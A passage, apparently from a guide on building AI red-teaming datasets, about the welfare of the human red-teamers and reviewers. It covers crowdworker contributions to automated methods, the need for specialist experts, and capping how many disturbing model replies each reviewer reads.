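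Automating red-teaming does not remove people's earlier work from the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues describe an automated method that began with attacks written by crowdworkers. A builder who uses such a method should trace those contributions too.

People are still useful where recognising harm depends on local knowledge. Kim and colleagues' participants drew on slights they had experienced or feared, including how parents in a competitive neighbourhood might talk about a tutor from a regional university. An outsider might not recognise the insult. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which human red teams were better than automated methods at finding stereotypes that depend on context or culture. The people best able to judge this material may also be the ones it hurts most, so a builder cannot protect them simply by hiring someone else.

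Red-teaming for specialist hazards requires people with relevant expertise. Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers ask about explosives and illegal drugs, but did not know whether the workers could tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. A chemist or weapons expert can, and is less likely to find a technical answer traumatic. For this work, the dataset builder has to worry more about keeping dangerous information secure.

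Automation can also leave people with a worse mix of tasks. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as software takes over routine labelling, people increasingly work on sensitive and complex material. Social media moderation has followed this pattern. Lewitzka and colleagues report that software removes most prohibited content, but each human moderator still assesses roughly 700 to 2,000 less clear-cut cases a day. On X, automated systems alone handled only 0.25% of the hate speech posts removed in the first half of 2024, according to figures that Park and colleagues cite. Today's models could probably handle a larger share, but people would still be left with the difficult posts.

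Suppose a red-teaming project produces 10,000 replies, of which 1,000 are disturbing. A model labels 8,500 of the harmless replies and 500 of the disturbing ones, and people review the remaining 1,000. This halves the total number of disturbing replies that people read, but a remaining reviewer who reads 100 replies a day now sees about 50 disturbing ones instead of 10.

The builder can prevent this by limiting how many disturbing replies each person reads, as well as their hours. With a limit of 10 a day each, five people could get through the 500 replies in two weeks, spending the rest of their time on ordinary comparisons at the same hourly rate. The model that sorts the replies can also estimate how disturbing each one is, so the builder can spread the worst across the team and let reviewers choose which topics to avoid.
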